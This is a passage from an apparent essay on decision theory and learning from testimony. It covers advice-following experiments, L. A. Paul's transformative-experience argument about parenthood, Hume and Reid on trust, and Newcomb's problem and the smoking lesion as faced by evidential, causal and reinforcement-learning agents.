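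In one treatment, players saw only the bet of the person before them. In another, they saw only that person's recommendation, A or B, and the adviser earned $1 if the next player bet correctly. Players chose a cutoff before seeing their own number, and the computer bet on A if the number was above the cutoff and on B if it was below.

Suppose you are second and you know that the first player bet on A. If that player sensibly used a cutoff of 0, their number is between 0 and 10, and 5 on average. Your best cutoff is therefore −5, so you bet on A unless your own number is low enough to outweigh that average. If the first player had instead advised you to bet on A, your best cutoff would be the same, because their best advice is to do what they did.

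People followed recommendations more readily than they copied bets. With advice, they also earned more and made choices closer to those the theory prescribes. The preference for advice might have arisen because advisers had already seen their own number when they gave it, while players who only bet had to set their cutoff before seeing theirs. Çelen and colleagues therefore ran a further treatment in which players saw their number before betting, and people were still less willing to copy bets than to follow advice.

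Perhaps people trust a recommendation more than a bet because the adviser has thought about what to tell them, and here the adviser also had a stake in the result. Players don't bet in order to inform others, and the next player may suspect that a bet was careless. In the treatment where players saw both the previous bet and the advice, some advisers recommended the bet they had not made themselves.

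If people neglect what an observed action reveals, testimony can lead to better choices than observation, even though it may not be better evidence. But each player played 15 rounds and learned the sum after each, so the experiment doesn't isolate what people do on their first turn.

### Described odds and sampled odds

Leong and Demski disagreed about whether it matters how an agent gets its information. Psychologists have tested this with simple gambles. In a well-known experiment published in 2004 by Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Ido Erev and Elke Weber, one group read a description of two options. Another group could draw from each option as often as they liked, without gaining or losing anything, before making one real choice.

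In one problem, people chose between 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of 32 points, with nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.1 × 32 = 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the certain option. Of those who read the description, 48% took the gamble, compared with 20% of those who had sampled the options.

Much of the explanation is that people drew few samples, typically about 15 in all, or roughly seven from each option. In seven draws from the gamble, the chance of never seeing the 32 is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The gamble looks worthless to someone who has seen only zeros. Someone who has seen one 32 in seven draws has an average of about 4.6, which makes the gamble look better than it is.

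The difference can also go the other way. When the choice was between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points, only 36% of those who read the description took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who sampled. Here the rare result is the bad one, a zero. It has a one in five chance on each draw, but more than half of the people who draw seven times will see it at most once.

These people did not have the same information, since a description of the true odds differs from a small sample. In 2008, Tim Rakow, Kali Demes and Ben Newell gave people descriptions that matched the samples others had drawn. Most of the difference in choices disappeared, which supports Leong's view that the content of the information matters more than how people get it. But in 2018, Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined data on more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found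 that small samples were the largest cause of the difference, but that some of it remained even when there was almost no sampling error. People seemed to weight the same probability differently depending on whether they had read or experienced it, at least when one of the options was certain.

Testimony can therefore be better than experience when rare results matter. Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in a thousand. A doctor who has given it to a hundred patients has about a 90% chance of never having seen the reaction, and could learn more about it from the package leaflet.

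## Deciding whether to have a child on other people's word

The visitors to the room with two buttons knew how much they would value the prize. A woman deciding whether to have her first child may know the medical facts, the costs and how other parents have fared, and still not know what being a parent would be like for her. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) argued that she therefore can't make the decision rationally in the way most people try to. Paul developed the idea in the book *Transformative Experience* (2014).

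### Paul's argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes two ways an experience can change a person. It transforms them epistemically if it teaches them what it is like, and they could only have learned this by having it. It transforms them personally if it changes their core preferences or life goals. Paul thinks having a first child normally transforms people epistemically, and transforms most of them personally as well.

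She argues against the common advice that a couple should imagine life with a child and life without one, and choose the one they would prefer. Her argument is roughly as follows.

1. For someone who decides this way, the value of having a child depends mostly on what it would be like for them.
2. They can't know what it would be like until they have a child.
3. If they don't know what an experience would be like, they can't rationally give it a value, even an approximate one.
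4. To choose rationally by the standard theory, they need at least an approximate value for each outcome.
5. So on this basis they can't rationally choose to have a child, and they can't rationally choose to remain childless either.

Paul supports the second step with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned every scientific fact about colour. When she first sees something red, she learns what red looks like. Paul adds that Mary could not have known beforehand whether the sight would delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Paul thinks looking after other people's children doesn't show someone well enough what having their own would be like, because it lacks the hormonal changes and the bond with one's own child.

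The rules for choice under ignorance don't help either, because they still require payoffs. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can use maximin and order the steak, because she knows what good and bad steak and seafood are like. If she has never tasted Vegemite or anything similar, Paul argues, she can't say how bad its worst outcome would be. Labelling the outcomes "delicious" and "disgusting" leaves out how intense each would be. She is like someone choosing between the sealed envelopes mentioned earlier.

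Considerations other than what parenthood is like may not settle whether to have a child. A woman may want to pass on her genes, but the experience of being a parent could be good or bad enough to outweigh that desire.

Paul and Demski start from a similar lack of experience but reach opposite conclusions. Demski held that an agent who has learned nothing may do anything, while Paul suggests that ordinary rationality may permit neither having a child nor remaining childless. But Paul's conclusion applies only to choices based on what parenthood would be like, not to a couple's decision to have a child because they want an heir or more help on the farm.

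### Learning the value without the experience

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, accept that nobody can fully know in advance what a new experience is like, but they reject the third step. In their example, a funfair has a "Mystery Closet" that gives people an experience they have never had. Thousands have gone in, and all of them greatly valued the experience. Mary doesn't know what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it too. Entry is free, so she should go in.

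Testimony is one source of evidence about whether an experience is enjoyable. Behaviour is another, since anyone watching a dog bound along a beach can tell that it is enjoying itself without knowing what it is like to be a dog. Similar experiences also provide evidence. If Mary hears that Vegemite is intensely salty and savoury, and she has hated every such food she has tried, she can expect to dislike it. Likewise, a childless kindergarten teacher who loves the work has some evidence about whether they would enjoy parenthood.

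They also point out that Paul's argument would apply even to a first date. The date might lead to parenthood, so anyone who couldn't assign a value to parenthood couldn't rationally accept the invitation.

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, rejects the second step as well as the third. She had a sister seven years younger and had watched a close friend raise a baby. When she became a parent, loving her own child felt much as she had imagined. Even someone who can't imagine it could rely on friends who describe what they have gained and lost by becoming parents.

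Richard Pettigrew calls the argument he shares with these critics the Fine-Graining Response. It treats the chooser's uncertainty about her own utilities like any other uncertainty, by dividing each state of the world according to how much she would value the outcome. Suppose a woman is sure that life without a child would be worth 3 to her. Life with one might be worth 10, with probability 0.6, or −5, with probability 0.4. Having a child has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, which is more than 3, so she should have one.

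If giving an outcome a value means estimating that value, this reply rejects the third step. If it means knowing the value, the reply rejects the fourth, because expected utility theory doesn't require her to know which value is the true one. Either way, she needs a reason for the 0.6, and much of it has to come from other people. In this example, she should have a child if the probability of the good outcome is above 8/15, or about 0.53. If her evidence supports any figure from 0.4 to 0.7, the permissive rule for imprecise probabilities allows either choice.

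Dougherty and colleagues agree that the evidence about parenthood is often this messy. They compare it to Adam Elga's puzzle in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag, and you have to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Nothing in the bag is a new kind of experience, so the difficulty isn't unique to transformative choices.

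Paul grants the main point in an extreme case. If a perfect physical duplicate of you had a child and told you what values to assign, she writes, you could use decision theory. She sets this aside as science fiction. She also thinks the duplicate probably couldn't teach you what having a child is like, so she allows that you could learn the value of having a child without learning what it is like. This reduces the third step to the claim that real informants are too unlike you, or too unlike one another. Dougherty and colleagues report that Paul made a similar concession to them. She agreed about the closet, but replied that in many real cases people vary widely in how they value the same experience.

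### Choosing by statistics

A woman could look up how parents generally fare instead of trying to imagine parenthood. Paul doubts this would help. The studies she cites are mixed and, on balance, discouraging. In one analysis of survey data, no group of parents reported better emotional well-being than people without children, whatever their income, education or marital status. Another study found higher life satisfaction among fathers but not among mothers. Harman cautions that such surveys measure everyday happiness, which may not be the main reason parenthood is valuable.

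Paul's other objection would apply even if the statistics were perfect. She imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one only because the figures show that childless people do better. She also imagines Anne, who has always expected parenthood to make her miserable but has a child because the figures show that parents do better. Paul finds both decisions bizarre, because each woman has to ignore her own feelings to be rational.

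Dougherty and colleagues don't find Anne bizarre. She wants her own preferences satisfied, and she has changed her mind because the figures are evidence about whether they will be.

Sally and Anne also don't have to ignore their feelings, since the statistics can take them into account. Suppose that of 100 parents, 60 had always wanted children and 48 of those are better off for having them, while only 10 of the other 40 are. Overall, 58% are better off, but the figure is 80% for people like Sally and 25% for people like Anne. Each woman should use the figure for people who felt as she does. Paul answers that research detailed enough to do this was only beginning, which was fair in 2015. She also suspects that even better research would be of limited help, because a woman can't know in advance whether she will be one of those who are better off, but Pettigrew's method requires only the probability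 that she will be.

Paul (2019) conceded more in *Reply to Symposiasts*. Replying to the psychologist Paul Bloom, she accepted that expert advice substitutes for the chooser's own missing estimate of the value. Her remaining objection concerned personal change. Suppose everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems content afterwards. Their contentment is a poor reason to have one, because the operation produced it. Similarly, vampires may truthfully report that they love being vampires, but you are not a vampire, and you may not care what your transformed self would enjoy.

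The lobotomy is a persuasive example partly because it damages the patient's ability to judge, whereas most parents can still weigh what they have lost. But Paul is right that you could learn from true testimony how you would feel afterwards and still not know whether to give more weight to your current preferences or to those you would acquire. Dougherty and colleagues regard this as an old problem about changing preferences, which can arise even when the new life involves no unfamiliar experience.

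Paul's own solution is to choose partly for the sake of finding out what the experience is like. Krister Bykvist (2015), reviewing *Transformative Experience*, summarises this as assigning value to the discovery whether the experience is good or bad. That value can't be enough by itself, since torture would also be a discovery. People who have never been tortured know to avoid it largely because of what others have said and how they behaved. *Choosing to be changed* objects that someone who decides only for the sake of discovery overlooks their practical identity and the moral reasons that bear on the choice.

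Authenticity is still in dispute. *When we really need decision theory. Transformative experiences and decisions* (2024) defends Pettigrew's method against the charge that anyone who uses it chooses inauthentically. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists reliance on testimony among the current replies to Paul. Dougherty and colleagues distinguish two ways a decision can be first-personal: you might imagine the outcome from the inside, or you might try to satisfy your own preferences. This seems to answer much of the inauthenticity charge, because authenticity plausibly requires the second, and you can do that with other people's evidence.

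### When a parent's report is worth acting on

A parent who honestly says she is glad she had a child may still mislead you about whether to have one. Harman describes a fourteen-year-old who reasons that she should have a baby now because she will love it and be glad she had it. Her prediction may well be true, but it doesn't support her conclusion, because once she loves a child, it is reasonable for her to be glad the child exists even if her life has gone worse than it would have otherwise. By contrast, a student who decides to study for an exam because she expects to be glad she did reasons well, since she will be glad about passing, which she already cares about.

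A report is evidence for a claim only if the speaker would be more likely to give that report if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose 95% of parents whose lives improved say they are glad they had children, and so do 90% of those whose lives got worse. If you thought it equally likely that a friend's life had improved or got worse, hearing her say she is glad should raise your probability that it improved only from 50% to about 51% (95/185).

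Harman recommends asking for reasons. If a mother's main reason is that she would otherwise not have her son, her answer is weak evidence of how the two lives compare. It is stronger evidence if she can describe what she gained and gave up, and what she would probably have done instead. If 80% of parents whose lives improved would give a favourable account of this kind, but only 30% of other parents would, hearing one would raise your probability that the parent's life improved from 50% to 80/110, or about 73%.

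A parent who tells you whether her life is better with a child can never compare that life with the one she would have had without a child, since she has lived only one of them. How much you can learn from her also depends on how closely her circumstances and temperament resemble yours, and on what parents leave out. Harman notes that for a long time nobody spoke publicly about how common postnatal depression was.

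### Earned trust and default trust

Philosophers have long disagreed about what entitles a listener to believe a speaker. David Hume argued in 1748 that we trust testimony because we have found that reports usually match the facts. On this view, testimony is like any other evidence, and a speaker or a kind of report needs a record of accuracy before we have reason to trust it.

Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that people are naturally disposed both to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. Children believe almost everything, and experience later teaches them when to doubt. On Reid's view, a listener may believe a speaker unless there is a reason not to. C. A. J. Coady defended a similar position in *Testimony* (1992). He objected that nobody has personally checked enough reports to do what Hume describes, and that most of what we call common experience is what other people have told us.

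More recent positions lie in between. Elizabeth Fricker holds that an adult listener should watch each speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence, but doesn't need to prove that testimony in general is reliable. Jennifer Lackey holds that the speaker's statement has to be reliable and the listener needs some positive reason to accept it. She imagines a man who sees an alien drop what looks like a diary in English. He has no reason to distrust it, but he has no idea whether aliens keep honest diaries or use these words as we do, so he shouldn't simply believe it.

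Some philosophers argue that, on particular subjects, we should by default accept what people tell us. *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege* (Chamberlain 2024) discusses David Borman's argument that each of us is best placed to understand our own experiences, so others should accept what we say about them, such as that a remark demeans us. Paul also wants people to give more credence to those whose experiences they can't imagine. Such a default would cover a mother's statement that her first year was lonely, but it is less clear that it would cover her statement that she is better off than if she had stayed childless.

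### The arithmetic of a record

Suppose you know nothing about how reliable a speaker is, and you give equal weight to every level of reliability from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). A speaker with reliability r makes nine true reports in a row with probability r⁹, and the average of r⁹ over all levels is 1/10. For ten in a row, the average is 1/11. After nine true reports in a row, the probability that the next is true is therefore (1/11)/(1/10) = 10/11. In general, after k true reports out of n, that probability is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 1/2 for a speaker with no record.

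Suppose the speaker answers a yes-or-no question and is as likely to be right when the true answer is yes as when it is no. If the report is true with probability t, a "yes" multiplies your odds that the answer is yes by t/(1 − t). The last column of the table assumes that you thought "yes" 30% likely before you asked.

| Record | Chance the next report is true | A "yes" multiplies your odds by | Your new probability |
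|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 true out of 1 | 2/3 | 2 | 46% |
| 8 true out of 9 | 9/11 | 4.5 | 66% |
| 9 true out of 9 | 10/11 | 10 | 81% |
| 0 true out of 9 | 1/11 | 0.1 | 4% |

The stranger's "yes" leaves your probability at 30%, because it is as likely to be wrong as right. A speaker who has always been wrong is more useful, since you can believe the opposite of what they say.

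Asking more strangers doesn't help by itself. Suppose three of them share the same unknown reliability, perhaps because they trained at the same school, and all three say yes. They are probably either very reliable or very unreliable, but you don't know which, so your probability should still be 30%. If they also agree on a second question, and you check and find that they were right, their "yes" to the first multiplies your odds by 20.

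A more specific report can be useful evidence even when its source has no track record. Suppose a stranger tells you the four-digit code for a door. If the stranger is right only half the time, and equally likely to give any of the other codes when wrong, the report raises your probability for that code from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2.

Someone with Reid's trusting disposition would start from a different prior. If they treated every stranger as having already made three true reports, they would give the first new report a 4/5 probability of being true. After nine more true reports, that probability would rise to 13/14, or about 93%, compared with 91% for someone who began with equal weights. The two would therefore differ much more in how far they trust strangers than in how far they trust old friends. Hume could also explain why most adults trust a stranger who tells them the time, because they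 have asked many strangers before.

### Checking the first report

To count nine true reports, you have to know that they were true. If a second person told you they were, you need that person's record, and if you learned that record from a third person, you need the third person's record too. Two people who vouch for each other don't solve the problem, because two liars could do the same. At some point you have to check a report without relying on anyone's word, for instance by looking for yourself, or else start with a prior that already favours trust.

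You also have to understand the words other people use. A child who has never matched "hot" to hot things can't find out whether someone who uses the word is right.

Leong said that an agent could learn from someone who has proved trustworthy. That reply works only for an agent that has already been able to check some reports, or whose prior inclines it to believe them. The reports it checks don't have to be about the problem it now faces. The reply also leaves open how far the agent can trust Omega's own word.

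A woman deciding whether to have a child can't test what her friends say about parenthood before she decides, but she can check what they told her about other experiences that were once new to her, such as living abroad or changing careers. If one friend has correctly predicted nine times out of nine whether she would like something, that friend's opinion deserves weight. How much weight depends on how similar she thinks those experiences are to having a child, which she can't learn from the friend's record.

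## Newcomb's problem and the predictor's record with other players

In Newcomb's problem, well-informed people draw opposite conclusions from the record of other players' results, however complete it is. A friend's description of parenthood presents a different difficulty, because the friend may differ from you in ways you can't check.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. One box holds $1,000. A second, closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor called Omega has already predicted your choice and put the million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. If Omega foresaw that you would toss a coin to decide, it left the box empty.

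Nozick had to explain why you would trust such a predictor. In 1974, Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* printed Nozick's comments on letters from readers of Scientific American. Nozick wrote there that the predictor has been right about your own choices "in many other situations", and about "the choices of many other people in the situation to be described". Your own experience therefore comes from other situations, and what you know about the predictor's accuracy in this problem comes from other people. In 1969, Nozick had also described many of these people as "similar to you".

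Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* stipulates that Omega never plays with the same person twice. The standard version is therefore a one-shot problem, but the chooser has already learned about it from others, as Leong said an agent could. Nozick doesn't say whether the chooser watched the earlier players or only heard about them.

### A record of 1,000 players

Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy. Suppose that 1,000 people have played before you, that 500 took one box and 500 took both, and that the predictor was right for 99% of each group.

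| Choice | Closed box full | Closed box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 495 players got $1,000,000 | 5 players got $0 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | 5 players got $1,001,000 | 495 players got $1,000 | $11,000 |

Under evidential decision theory, you value an act by what you should expect if you learned you had done it, so you use the probability of each state given the act. The record suggests a 99% chance of a full box if you take one box and a 1% chance if you take both. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so you take one box.

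Under causal decision theory, you value an act by what it would bring about. Your choice can't affect what is already in the closed box, so you use the same probability p of a full box for both acts. You might set p at 1/2 because half the earlier players found a full box. The closed box alone is worth $1,000,000 × p, and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, so you should take both whatever p is.

Both theories use the same table, but the evidential chooser compares its rows, while the causal chooser compares the two entries within each column, where the players who took both boxes always got $1,000 more. William Bamberger, an economist whose letter Nozick discussed, complained that people who favour one box compare the average payoffs of two groups, when they should compare the two payoffs open to one person. The groups did face different boxes, since 99% of the players who took one box had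 a full one in front of them, compared with 1% of those who took both. Comparing patients who took the new drug with those who didn't had the same problem, because doctors gave the drug mainly to their hardest cases.

Nozick replied that this doesn't settle the matter, because we still need to know which probabilities an individual should use to work out their own payoffs. The record doesn't determine those probabilities, however many players it includes.

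### Why the richer players may not have chosen better

In 1972, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel and the philosopher Avishai Margalit defended taking one box. They accepted that the choice doesn't cause the million to be there, but thought you should act as if it did, because everything known about earlier games shows that people who take one box become rich.

David Lewis, who favoured taking both boxes, later gave the argument from wealth its usual name, "Why ain'cha rich?" One-boxers ask why two-boxers have so little money if they are so rational. Lewis answered that nearly all two-boxers faced an empty closed box, so they never had a chance at the million. The most they could get was $1,000, which they got. Nearly all one-boxers could have had $1,001,000 but left $1,000 behind. If regret is measured only against what the boxes held, every one-boxer has a regret of $1,000 and every two-boxer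 has none.

A one-boxer can reply that the two-boxers could foresee ending up with less money. They weren't trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick noted that people who accept the causal argument expect to get only $1,000, and that several of his correspondents regretted that rational people would do worse than irrational ones.

Under either theory, you should bind yourself to taking one box before the prediction if you can and Omega will take this into account, because your precommitment would then cause Omega to fill the box. The disagreement concerns someone who made no such precommitment, as it does in counterfactual mugging.

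Testimony complicates the problem because a friend's advice can conflict with the lesson most people would draw from the earlier players, which is to take only the closed box. Suppose the closed box is transparent at the back, and a friend who wants you to be rich has been looking into it. Whether she sees a million or nothing, she will want you to take both boxes, so you know her advice without hearing it. An evidential chooser can answer that her advice is no evidence about the contents, since she would give it in either case. A causal chooser can reply that it doesn't have to be, because taking both boxes would get you more money whatever the closed box contains.

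Of the first 148 readers who wrote to Scientific American about the problem, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Professional philosophers leaned the other way in a 2020 survey, with 39.0% choosing both boxes and 31.2% choosing one, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

### What the record shows about the next player

With these payoffs, an evidential chooser who cares only about the expected amount of money should take one box if Omega is right more than 50.05% of the time. A single correct prediction may be enough evidence for that. Suppose the chooser starts by giving equal weight to every level of reliability, as with the unfamiliar speaker in the previous section, and assumes that Omega is equally reliable about players who take one box and players who take both. With no record, the chance that Omega has predicted the chooser correctly is 1/2. Taking both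 boxes is then worth $501,000 and taking one is worth $500,000, so the first player should take both. After the chooser has seen one correct prediction, the chance rises to 2/3. One box is then worth about $667,000, compared with $334,000 for both, so the chooser should take one.

This assumes that the record applies to you. Suppose Omega asks only where each player grew up and fills the closed box for anyone from the coast. Of the 500 players from the coast, 495 took one box, and of the 500 from inland, 495 took both. These figures produce the same table as before. But if you know how Omega predicts and you grew up inland, you know that your closed box is empty. An evidential chooser would then take both boxes, because taking one would no longer be evidence that the closed box holds a million.

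Under evidential decision theory, a 99% record therefore supports taking one box only if your choice gives you new information about the contents. Nozick's suggestion that the predictor might measure the state of your brain makes this more plausible, since you couldn't easily check those measurements yourself.

In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, John Leslie (1991) imagines a chooser who has played 20,000 earlier rounds himself, often deciding at the last moment and as randomly as he could. The predictor has been right every time. This is direct exposure, and the random choices serve the same purpose as random assignment in a clinical trial. A predictor that relied only on where he grew up could not have predicted them all correctly.

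Even this record doesn't end the disagreement. Leslie quotes Lewis as saying that it is rational to take the thousand "no matter how reliable the predictive process may be". Leslie would take one box. He supposes that the predictor has run an accurate computer model of him, so by taking one box he ensures that the model did the same, although he doesn't cause it to. He calls this "quasi-causation" and thinks it is as good as causation for getting what one wants. Lewis could accept Leslie's account of how the predictor works and still take both boxes.

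Lewis also observed that the easiest replica of a person to find is another person in the same predicament. If the two of you are somewhat alike, watching the other person choose can help you predict your own choice. Leslie holds that even a crude replica can make it rational to take one box, if its choice matches yours often enough given the sums at stake.

### A learner that plays many times

So far, the chooser has had a description of the problem and needed a rule for acting on it. In a comment on Lukas Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the theory of learning agents, rejected treating the description and the rule separately.

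1. Decision theorists usually assume that an agent can first learn a model of the world and then ask which rule to use for acting on it.
2. A model of a given type means something only if there is also a method for learning models of that type. Realistic agents have to learn everything they know, including that Omega predicts well.
3. Learning normally requires a sequence of events, so one can study a version of Newcomb's problem that repeats.
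4. In the repeated version, any reinforcement learner, meaning a program that adjusts its choices to the rewards it receives, will come to take one box because that act brings it the money.
5. The learner then believes that taking one box causes the money to appear. This isn't physical causation, but it is the relation that the learner has found between its acts and its rewards.

A simple learner could track its average payoff from each act, mostly choose the act with the higher average, and occasionally try the other. Against a predictor that is right about 99% of the learner's actual choices, the averages will approach $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The learner will settle on one box without using evidential or causal decision theory.

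A causal theorist could object that the learner has kept too little information. If it also recorded whether the closed box was full each round, it could compare payoffs within each column of the table and find that taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more. But it couldn't tell from those records whether a full box would have stayed full if it had chosen differently. If it assumed the box would have, and took both boxes every time, it would earn about $11,000 a round.

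Demski agreed with Kosoy that one can't separate learning from deciding, which fits his later demand for an account of how an agent comes to believe it is in a decision problem. They disagreed about how much the lesson of repeated play applies to an agent with little future to consider.

Suppose the predictor can't foresee your present choice and expects you to repeat your last one. Taking one box now then costs you $1,000 in this round and brings you $1 million in the next. If a dollar in the next round is worth δ dollars to you now, you should take one box when δ is above 0.001, because δ × $1,000,000 is then more than $1,000. A causal chooser would agree, because the present choice affects what is in the next box. In the last round there is no next box, so you should take both. Success at this repeated game is therefore a poor guide to the one-shot problem, where the predictor has already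 made the only prediction that matters.

Kosoy accepted that an agent who cared little enough about later rounds should take both boxes against a predictor of this kind. Demski asked about a predictor that is likely to be right even in the first round because it has studied the agent's program. An agent who takes both boxes could then wish it had been an agent who takes one, even if it cares only about that round. Kosoy answered that the agent must somehow have learned that the predictor gets first rounds right. It might have learned this by meeting many predictors in turn, but then it would again have learned a model in which taking one box brings the money.

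Under her answer, an agent that plays each predictor only once can still learn from the other predictors it has met. It might also learn from other people's games, if its model treats their choices and its own as the same kind of act. Whether it should do so depends on how similar the choices are, the same question that arose with the buttons and the clinical trials.

### When the predictor knows only the odds

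Kosoy's result depends on what the predictor foresees. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies predictors that know an agent's policy but not the outcome of any random choice within it. Such a policy can mix acts, for example by taking one box with a probability of 90%.

Let x be the probability that the agent takes only the closed box. In their version, the predictor fills that box with probability x. A full box adds 10 to the reward, and taking both boxes adds 5. Taking only the closed box is therefore worth 10x on average, and taking both is worth 10x + 5. The agent's expected reward is x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x.

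| Probability of taking one box | Value of taking one | Value of taking both | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is always to take one box. But given any policy, taking both is the better act.

Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every act the agent might take under it has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking both boxes is the only strongly ratifiable policy. An agent who follows it would get 0 instead of 5 by taking one box once, whereas an agent who always takes one box would get more, 15, by taking both once. No mixed policy meets the condition.

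They proved a result about a large class of learners, which estimate the value of each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. If the estimates become accurate and the learner settles on a policy, that policy must be strongly ratifiable. Suppose a learner takes one box 99% of the time. When it takes both, it usually finds the closed box full and gets 15, so it starts taking both more often. The predictor then fills the box less often and the average payoff of each act falls, but taking both still averages 5 more. If the learner settles on a policy, that policy will earn 5, although always taking one box would have earned 10.

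This doesn't contradict Kosoy, whose learner finds an empty box when it experiments with taking both, because the predictor foresaw that choice. This learner finds a full box because the predictor knew only that such experiments were rare. Bell and colleagues point out that the more usual version, in which the predictor foresees the actual choice with fixed accuracy, is an ordinary learning problem. Kosoy herself had said that a predictor that responds to probabilities is harder to learn about from experience, and she thought counterfactual mugging was harder still.

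Less experimentation would help the agent here, although it hurt the agent in the earlier example that never tried action B. Without a guarantee that the learner keeps trying every act, Bell and colleagues could show only that its final policy is weakly ratifiable, meaning that the acts it takes have equal value. Always taking one box meets this condition. A learner that started with a low estimate of the value of taking both boxes, and never tried it, could keep earning 10 forever.

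The theorem also doesn't imply that a learner will settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities you will be in tomorrow and goes there to meet you. Bell and colleagues show that the best policy, going to each city with equal probability, is also the only strongly ratifiable one. But a learner that always gives most of its probability to the act it currently rates highest can't follow that policy, so it never settles if it keeps exploring.

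Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's 2023 theory of bounded inductive rationality gives a clearer result for a predictor that foresees actual choices. Suppose an agent keeps taking both boxes and expects about $11,000 a round. A hypothesis that predicts $980,000 from taking one box exceeds that estimate, so the agent must test it. The tests earn about $990,000 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis. As before, the theory doesn't specify when the agent must start testing, so it doesn't determine what a first-time player should do.

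### The smoking lesion

Nozick argued for taking both boxes by describing a case where acting on a correlation would be absurd. A man knows that one of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a tendency towards a scholarly life. The son would prefer to be an academic but considers becoming a baseball player, because that choice would be evidence that he doesn't have the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the son's career can't change who his father is.

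The smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, has the same structure. In *Smoking Lesion*'s version, you would prefer to smoke whether or not you had cancer. Suppose smoking is worth 1 to you and cancer is worth −100. Everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does, and 80% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 20% of non-smokers. A simple evidential calculation gives −79 for smoking and −20 for refraining. A causal chooser smokes, because smoking adds 1 with or without the lesion. Most people, including many who would take one box from Omega, think the causal answer is right in this problem.

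In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski objects that the statistics in the usual version are inconsistent with the agents it is supposed to test. If everyone in the population chose by the evidential calculation, nobody would smoke, with or without the lesion. Smoking would then not be correlated with the lesion, so the 80% figure could not be true of this population. The figure might come from people who smoke out of craving, but then an evidential agent would need some reason to think it also applied to people who decide by calculation.

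*The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* divides the possibilities in a similar way. If the lesion doesn't affect your ability to reason, a decision to smoke that results from reasoning isn't correlated with cancer, and you should smoke. If it does, the question is ill defined, because you may be unable to carry out some of the strategies you are comparing.

Newcomb's problem passes this kind of check because Omega can predict well whether the players reason evidentially or causally. If every player reasons evidentially and takes one box, Omega can predict that and fill every opaque box, and if every player reasons causally and takes both, it can leave every opaque box empty. In either population, a newcomer could learn that Omega predicts well from the results of earlier players.

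One can defend stipulated cases against Demski's demand. Nozick's example separates two things that usually go together, whether an act is evidence of a result and whether it causes that result. It isn't meant to describe how a man would learn about his genes. A theory of choice should specify what to do with given information, and how the agent got that information is a separate question. Leong made a related point in reply to Kosoy. Calculus treats space as infinitely divisible, but one can use it to find the volume of a sphere without believing that space really is. Similarly, one can use a model that separates learning from deciding without believing that they are separate.

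An approximation of this sort is safe if removing it would barely change the answer. In the smoking lesion, asking where the statistics came from can remove the correlation that the evidential calculation relies on, so the approximation can affect the answer. In Newcomb's problem, the statistics come from the record of earlier players, and evidential and causal decision theory still disagree when the player knows that record.

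Demski also tried to repair the smoking lesion problem. He imagined equal numbers of two types of robot, one of which likes smoking. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every robot that likes smoking, whether or not it smokes. Each robot uses its preferences to calculate what to do, but it has no beliefs about them and can't observe its calculations. It can infer its type only from what it does. Smoking is worth 10 to robots that like it and −1 to the others, destruction is worth −100 to all of them, and every robot occasionally smokes by accident.

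If robots that like smoking did so freely, smoking would be nearly conclusive evidence of destruction and an evidential robot would stop, but if they smoked only by accident, it would be no evidence and the robot would start. They therefore end up smoking one and a half times as often as the accidental rate. At that rate, smoking raises a robot's probability of destruction from 50% to 60%, which exactly offsets the pleasure. Giving up nearly all their smoking saves none of these robots from destruction. Causal robots that like smoking would smoke and be 10 better off. A robot could learn these facts by watching others, so the case meets Demski's own demand, though he admits that the robots are badly designed.

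A reply to his post changed the payoffs so that the causal robot does worse. Smoking is now worth 10 if the hunter is about to destroy the robot and −90 otherwise, because it makes the robot very ill. Not smoking is worth 0. Robots of the other type never smoke. An evidential robot that likes smoking takes its own choice to smoke as proof of its type, expects to be destroyed, and smokes for a gain of 10. A causal robot starts with even odds about its type, expects smoking to be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40, and refrains. Another contributor defended the causal robot, arguing that a robot that can't observe its likes shouldn't use them as evidence.

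## Counterfactual mugging: what can be learned by watching and by being told

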